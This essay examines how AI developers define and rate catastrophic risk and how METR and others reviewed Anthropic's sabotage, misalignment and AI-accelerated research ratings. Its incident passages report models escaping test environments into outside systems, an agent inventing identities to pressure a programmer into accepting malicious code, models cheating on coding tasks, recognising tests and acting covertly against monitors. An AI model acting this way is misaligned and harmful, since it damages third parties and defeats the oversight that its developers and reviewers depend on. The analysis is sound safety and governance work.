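Lawmakers have defined the harm most precisely. California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with this one for future rules on AI developers. Its own scaling policy instead gives catastrophic risk its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. If someone used a model to kill 200 people, this would be a catastrophe under SB 53, but it would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and probably below what Anthropic's risk reports cover.

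The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess a common list of risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The companies set their own risk levels for each, so the code relies on their own documents, as does California's law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine could make companies keep their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to word those commitments vaguely.

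The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a scale that rates events instead of models. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where people have fundamentally lost their means of control. An analyst first looks for warning signs such as deception, manipulation or a model acquiring resources without permission. An incident reaches Level 2 when it spreads from a test environment to real systems and several observations point to the same warning sign.

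IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to three sets of incidents from that summer:

- OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations.
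- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 17 unauthorised actions in its own cyber tests, 15 by an agent running Claude Mythos 5 and two by one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer refused.

IST put all the incidents at Level 2. This is one of the few ratings that place different developers' models on a single scale, and it is based on what the models did, so it does not depend on each company's definition of misalignment. But Level 2 is broad enough to include both a break-in lasting several days and Anthropic's six runs, in which the instructions had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. IST also treats the incidents as occurring in deployment and not just in testing, which is debatable because all of them began in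 tests and some safety filters were off. The scale rates events, so it cannot rate a dangerous model that has not yet done anything wrong.

Other organisations score the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

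All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The researchers wanted a probability and a severity, backed by pairs of measurable conditions. As a hypothetical example, a company could promise that if a model raises novices' success in a laboratory trial by more than 10 percentage points, its filters must stop at least 99% of test attacks. An outsider could check both conditions. Most companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

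The frameworks in this study date from 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic replaced its safety levels. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The criteria came from an earlier proposal led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, so the scores partly measure agreement with that proposal.

The Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence up to June 2026, covers practice as well as policy. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The institute recommended that each of the first four companies adopt quantitative or measurable thresholds. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

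Both scoring exercises ranked Anthropic first, which is some evidence that they measure something real, although the same published policies influenced both. Neither measures risk, however, since the company with the best framework may also have the most capable model, and so pose a greater danger than a company with a poor framework and a weak model.

### Whether to fix the terms now

Some of the companies' promises depend on comparisons between companies that their ratings do not allow. Anthropic has committed to delaying a highly capable model if necessary when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and has made separate commitments for when its competitors have strong safety measures. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of pausing frontier development,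 but only if other leading companies stop under identical and verifiable terms. Identical terms would require the companies to agree on what they are measuring.

Common terms would also make it harder for developers to weaken a standard unnoticed. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects these developers to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people applying them, and outsiders have no fixed standard for assessing that judgement.

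The main argument against fixing the terms early is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Tests also go out of date quickly, because once every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, a threshold based on it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers might also train their models to score just below a published threshold, which would make the ratings look more precise but be less accurate. If the agreed threshold were too lenient, every company would underrate its risks in the same way.

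These objections apply much more to the cut-offs than to the description of what a rating means. A company doesn't need to know which test will matter in two years to state whether its rating applies before or after safeguards, how much harm counts, which period it covers and what range of probabilities it means by "low". The results of Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar division. The industry's best practices would together score 75% on governance, where companies can copy older industries, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, where suitable methods may not exist yet.

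Even if AI companies agreed on a unit, they would still disagree about the danger, as the chemical engineers did when they all estimated accidents per year. But readers would be able to see that two companies disagreed about the danger and were not just using different words. The first version could also be revised later, as the World Health Organization's epidemic readiness forms were.

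## Outside reviews of AI developers' misuse and misalignment ratings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk ratings since 2025. It has accepted every overall misalignment rating it reviewed, even where it found parts of the reasoning weak. OpenAI has also asked outsiders to examine a rating, and Anthropic has had its own staff and one of its models review its reports. In nearly all these reviews, the reviewer critiqued the developer's rating instead of producing a new one.

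### The pilot report of 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the risk reports it now issues regularly. The report rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Its conclusion depended mainly on three claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

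METR began its review in August, when Anthropic sent it the full draft. METR also saw a draft of an internal review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model was below a capability threshold, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one.

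One assumption concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's staff and automated monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which they could miss if training had taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an account of how it had addressed the problem.

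The company found this error itself after METR asked for the evidence behind a short answer. METR had fewer ways to check the other answers. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, to see whether their accounts matched, but completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models.

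METR had three significant objections to the final report. It thought a lack of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence of good intentions than Anthropic believed. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR still accepted the rating, largely because the model seemed too limited to do serious damage and earlier models had caused none.

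An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic probably resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

METR agrees with Anthropic in its summary that the risk is "low", but in its detailed conclusions it agrees that the risk is "very low". These are different ratings on Anthropic's scale, and moving from one to the other was a contested decision for the company in 2026. METR apparently judged whether the argument was good enough to support a reassuring conclusion, rather than rating the risk afresh.

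### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again rating the risk as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the complete text, a draft of the internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also had results from its own tests, so some of its evidence did not come from Anthropic. In one set of programming tasks, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not looked for cheating in the same way both times.

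The first of METR's two major disagreements was about Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial, and that Anthropic had not investigated how this affected the model's behaviour. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected they had missed more. It recorded its view of the claim as "uncertain", the least favourable verdict in the review.

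The other disagreement was about how capable the model was. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. Three employees originally thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and the risk report gave the result as none out of 16.

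METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on these employees. They might equally have misunderstood the question at first, which would make their final answers more accurate. But if Anthropic questioned only the employees who had given a worrying answer, the follow-up could only make the result less worrying. An employee who had wrongly answered "no" would have had no reason to reconsider. An organisation that sends back only its high risk ratings for review creates the same bias, even if every conversation is fair.

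Anthropic also volunteered that one of its own experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. It told METR that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

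METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. In its updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues and raised its verdict on one of the four main claims from "mostly agree" to "agree". Most of the withdrawn objections were about how Anthropic had explained its reasoning. For example, it had left out a step in an argument or had treated two separate claims as one. The two major disagreements remained. Resolving them called for new experiments, which Anthropic could hardly have done in a week.

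METR also objected that the 2026 report left out a condition. The 2025 report had said its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. Restoring this condition would have been easy, but METR was still asking for it after the revision.

METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the first, because it describes the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both lets outsiders compare the objections before and after the revision. The overall rating was the same in both versions.

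### Weeks without a major incident

METR added that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. METR needed this evidence, which was separate from Anthropic's argument, partly because it found the argument weak in places.

A few weeks without an incident are even weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe than ten years without one. They are stronger evidence if a dangerous model would probably have caused smaller incidents first. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 4% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that such a model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within a month. After a month without one, the reviewer's estimate should fall from 4% to about 2%. If a misaligned model would have only a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in that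 month, the estimate should fall only to 3.6%.

The reasoning also depends on someone noticing the incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. As in the three incidents the company disclosed in July, Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Nobody at Anthropic knew of the January incident when METR completed its review in March. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the discovery to August.

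This does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use. It is also unclear how much the incident counts against the model, given what Anthropic had told the model. The company wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Still, one reason METR knew of no serious incident involving Opus 4.6 was that nobody had yet searched the records thoroughly.

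METR contributed to the discovery only indirectly. When Anthropic searched its test runs in July, it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It noticed the omission while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so Anthropic found the incident before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, which turned up no further cases of similar severity.

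Evidence from experience after release also comes too late to inform the decision to release. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were both in public use before METR finished reviewing them. Its reviews could influence how Anthropic monitored those models and assessed the next ones, but not Anthropic's decision to release these two when it did.

### The August 2026 report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's October review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited than the two earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the August report's methodology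 but affirmed that the risk is low.

| Report | Anthropic's rating | What METR used besides the report | METR's view of the rating | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Internal review, test samples, checklist answers, one staff interview | Agreed | Anthropic corrected an answer about training and revised its argument |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Internal review, answers to questions, METR's own tests, weeks of public use | Agreed | Anthropic clarified its argument and METR withdrew eight objections |
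| Misalignment section, August 2026 | Low | Nothing | Agreed, according to Mowshowitz | The report was already public |

METR's agreement in October is weaker evidence than its agreement in March, because it had no way to check the report's facts.

METR's agreement with Anthropic about misalignment is stronger evidence than it would be if METR always agreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, accepts that this risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed a warning threshold.

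Two of METR's earlier objections also resemble limitations that Anthropic now acknowledges. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than it believes. Its staff could have thought of both limitations without METR. Mowshowitz complains that in several places in the report, Anthropic concedes an objection of this kind without changing its conclusion.

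### OpenAI's review of gpt-oss

OpenAI used outside reviewers before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI therefore tested a version it had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold.

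The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI showed them an early draft of its method and some unpublished details, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test with the current version and added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that could not have been in the model's training data.

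One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to stop using an older troubleshooting test in its risk criteria. OpenAI accepted that the test had limitations but thought it still provided a useful signal. It also declined to give the model repeated attempts at every test and count the best one, because it expected little improvement. Repeated attempts can only raise the measured ability, so if OpenAI was wrong, its rating was too low.

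These reviewers influenced OpenAI's measurements more than METR influenced Anthropic's, since most of the revisions in Anthropic's case were to the argument. New tests could in principle have pushed gpt-oss over the threshold, but OpenAI still rated it below High. The share of recommendations that a company adopts is a poor measure of a review's value, because one rejected recommendation can matter more than ten accepted ones. The reviewers advised on the method, and the model card includes no separate rating from them.

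### Reviewers inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the pilot report, and Anthropic published their review with METR's. Anthropic gave both groups the complete text and edited the report after receiving their comments (Anthropic, 2025), so it is not always clear whose objection led to a particular change.

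The two reviews are also less independent of each other than they appear. METR read a draft of the internal review during its own work in both 2025 and 2026. This saved time and showed METR where insiders had doubts, but METR might also have adopted the insiders' view of which problems mattered. Agreement between the two reviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate opinions. METR could avoid this by recording its own verdict before reading the internal review.

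For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also used an AI reviewer. It gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by the misalignment rating, access to internal messages, documents and code. The task was to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this took 24 minutes. The resulting review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. It described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms:

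- One part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Good results on those tests are weaker evidence if the model has already seen them.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, although it could have published a less detailed account.

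Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worthwhile with more time.

If Mythos 5 were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had missed, its favourable comments about its own risk would be worthless. Its criticisms are more useful, because staff can check them against the company's records without trusting the model. The same applies to a human reviewer with a conflict of interest, such as an auditor the client chose.

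Claude also had much more access than METR. It could search Anthropic's internal records, while METR's reviewers of the same section had only the report, so METR could not have known about an omitted incident unless someone told it. The least independent reviewer was therefore the best placed to find omissions. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges were independent and could also take their own measurements.

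### Why the misalignment rating rose

An accident at OpenAI did more to raise Anthropic's misalignment rating than two outside reviews of Anthropic's argument. No outside reviewer had asked for the increase. METR agreed with the "very low" rating in March, and its review of the August report appeared two months after the rating changed. The cybersecurity incidents behind the change included Anthropic's own, which it found by searching its records. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic began the search because of events at OpenAI.

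The Next Web reports that, according to the AI-written review, senior people disagreed over whether to raise the rating. METR may have strengthened the case for the higher rating, because it had been warning since 2025 that Anthropic was too confident in some of its evidence. But no published account credits METR with the change.

A reviewer could have argued for a higher rating without seeing any confidential information. Mowshowitz points out that the report rates the overall risk as "very low" but rates one component of it, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its components, so if "low" means the same thing throughout the report, the overall rating should be at least "low".

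The reviews by METR and the advisers on gpt-oss therefore changed the developers' reasons and some of their tests, but none of their published ratings. This does not prove that the ratings were right to begin with, because the reviews may have shifted opinions by too little to change a rating. For example, METR wrote in 2025 that one of its disagreements had slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

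Reviewers may also have influenced the ratings before they saw them. Anthropic's staff knew that METR would read the pilot report, and might have chosen a more careful rating for that reason, as the Argentine loan officers did when they expected a successor. They might instead have been more generous, like the Swiss loan officers. There is no way to tell, because Anthropic has not published a comparable report that it expected nobody to review.

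### The gap in the weapons filters

The other rating that Anthropic raised in August was for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, but now thought it had been "low" even then, because of the eleven-month gap in the filters on its contractors' platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, calls this correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

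The Next Web reports that the same setting had turned off the filters and the recording of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic's review staff therefore received nothing from these platforms that could have alerted them. To check for misuse, the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers.

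Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 of those from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reasonably good evidence that nothing serious happened, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

It is not publicly known who discovered the gap. The Next Web names no discoverer, and the security blogger says only that Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning of it. Investigating the tip might have led Anthropic to the missing filters, but The Next Web treats the two problems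 as separate incidents and reports no connection.

METR was not in a position to find the gap, because the pilot report explicitly excluded help with biological weapons and the report on Opus 4.6 was about what the model might do on its own. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered misalignment and automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August report.

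Even a reviewer of the February report's section on weapons would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so it made no claims about them for a reviewer to question. Asking for records of blocked or suspicious exchanges might not have helped either, because the reviewer could have taken a lack of records as evidence that no misuse had occurred.

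A reviewer could have found the gap by asking for a complete list of the routes through which people reach the models, and then for proof that the filters worked on each one. Anthropic's staff could have shown this by sending a harmless test message that the filters were supposed to block. The reviewer would not have needed to estimate the chance of a biological attack. METR did something similar in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to confirm an assumption about training and then requested the evidence.

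Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check their systems for similar gaps. When the report came out in August, The Next Web observed that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

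## Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will speed up AI research, and METR criticised this rating more severely than the one for misalignment. In February 2026 the company rated the risk as very low. METR reviewed that rating in May, then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. It published its findings a few days before Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own warning threshold.

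### Two years of progress in one

The danger is a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. If AI models do much of the work of building the next model, that model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work on the one after it. Each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe.

Anthropic's threshold is meant to give early warning of this. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. This work takes time and money, which gives the company a reason to conclude that it is still below the threshold. But in 2026 Anthropic was preparing to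 sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating.

The wording of the threshold has changed. In 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, a model would cross it if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or if it sped up progress too much. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic mainly argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. By August the test was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information*.

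AI could more than double the pace of research without fully automating it. For example, AI might write all the code and run all the experiments, tripling the pace, while people still decide what to study. Conversely, a model might do everything an entry-level researcher does but barely raise the pace, if the company is short of computing power for experiments rather than junior staff.

An advantage of the August wording is that people can try to measure whether the threshold has been met, but it leaves open which years count as the baseline and whether AI has to cause the whole increase.

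### The survey of 16 employees

Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for its models, so the February rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6. In March, METR criticised the follow-up to that survey, and in May it examined the survey itself and found more problems.

The main question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The least worrying answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 45% or at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

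The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. At the top, Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic had also miscounted when it reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five employees Anthropic followed up with had never directly answered the question. Only four had therefore revised their answers, and the correct result was fifteen people below 50% and one unknown. Anthropic said the fifth person had clearly been answering a different question, which may be true. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but found no sign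 that the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

Even a well-designed survey might not have been reliable. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these made it doubt that people can judge the effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful about employees' predictions for a model they had barely used.

METR also found other gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, without showing that AI research would be automated first. It also assumed that the risk was low unless AI could fully automate research. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate progress while people still set the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but recorded "uncertain" on whether this was enough to call the risk low.

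METR nevertheless accepted the rating of "very low", but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field. Some information that Anthropic shared privately also helped, including examples of the model's mistakes. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would not know that METR had supplied much of the evidence.

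The review led to small corrections, but the rating stayed the same. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it dropped those two objections from the updated review. By the time the review came out on 8 May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

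METR also recommended measurements that might give earlier warning than a survey, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing power researchers need than before to get the same result) and spending on research resources. Later in the year, METR studied data of this kind inside the company.

### Faster, but "by less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic accepted that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe it had doubled the pace. The company concluded that it had not met the threshold and rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

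It is hard to tell whether the August rating of "low" was an increase from February. METR took the February rating to be "very low", but Anthropic called the risk "low for the time being" in one passage of the February report. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, treats the August rating as unchanged.

Other figures from the company suggested a much larger effect than a factor of 2. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, combined the figure with standard economic assumptions and estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, though some colleagues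 at METR disagreed. In April, Anthropic employees had estimated the gain at a factor of 4. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

A large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain overall. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. If coding takes 60% of the time, the work takes 0.46 of the time and the researcher is 2.2 times as fast. Whether the overall speedup is above or below 2 therefore depends on a fairly small difference in how researchers spend their time. The company may gain less than its researchers do, because they all share a limited supply of computing power.

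In the August report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The statement was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the published risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

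### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

The main published estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI developed the index, and Anthropic maintains its own version. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years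 from October 2023.

In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic gave an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

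Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, and METR's team did not fully agree.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, so the true ratio could be above or below 2. If the interval is treated as a range of likely values, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. A company that must act only when its best estimate reaches 2 would do nothing at 1.9. It would have to act much earlier if the rule required action unless it could rule out a ratio of 2. That stricter rule suits an early warning better, because the purpose is to prepare before the danger arrives.

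METR then had to work out how much of the increase was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The timing also pointed to AI, because the faster progress began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

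METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered this very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Employees had answered the polls with little thought, and a gain in individual productivity does not produce an equal gain for the company.

The table applies three readings of the threshold to the same estimate. The third assumes, for illustration, that AI was already adding 10% to the pace before October 2025.

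| What has to double | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The total pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's estimate | 1.9 |
| The pace, counting only the increase that AI caused | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.7 |
| The total pace, compared with a period without any help from AI | 1.9 × 1.1 | 2.1 |

Two people who accept all of METR's measurements could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The August wording seems closest to the third reading because it refers to "pre-AI-assisted" progress, but nobody knows exactly how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

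METR's separate review of the August risk report, also published on 5 November, found that the risk was low and that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because research can speed up considerably before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

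### Objections, and the evidence nobody else can see

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested another explanation for the test scores. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier ones, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord calculates that without this jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about computing power doesn't fully answer this, because a company can increase its computing power steadily and still use much more of it in one run.

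Adding the newest unreleased models, though, raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos had been only a one-off jump, these later models should have brought the estimate back down. This counts against Ord's explanation, unless they also came from unusually large runs.

AI can also improve faster for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration, which began in late 2025. The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or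 that its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, test scores sometimes miss important progress. AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics, although its scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much.

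METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly always got a result close to 2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the finding, but was convinced by it.

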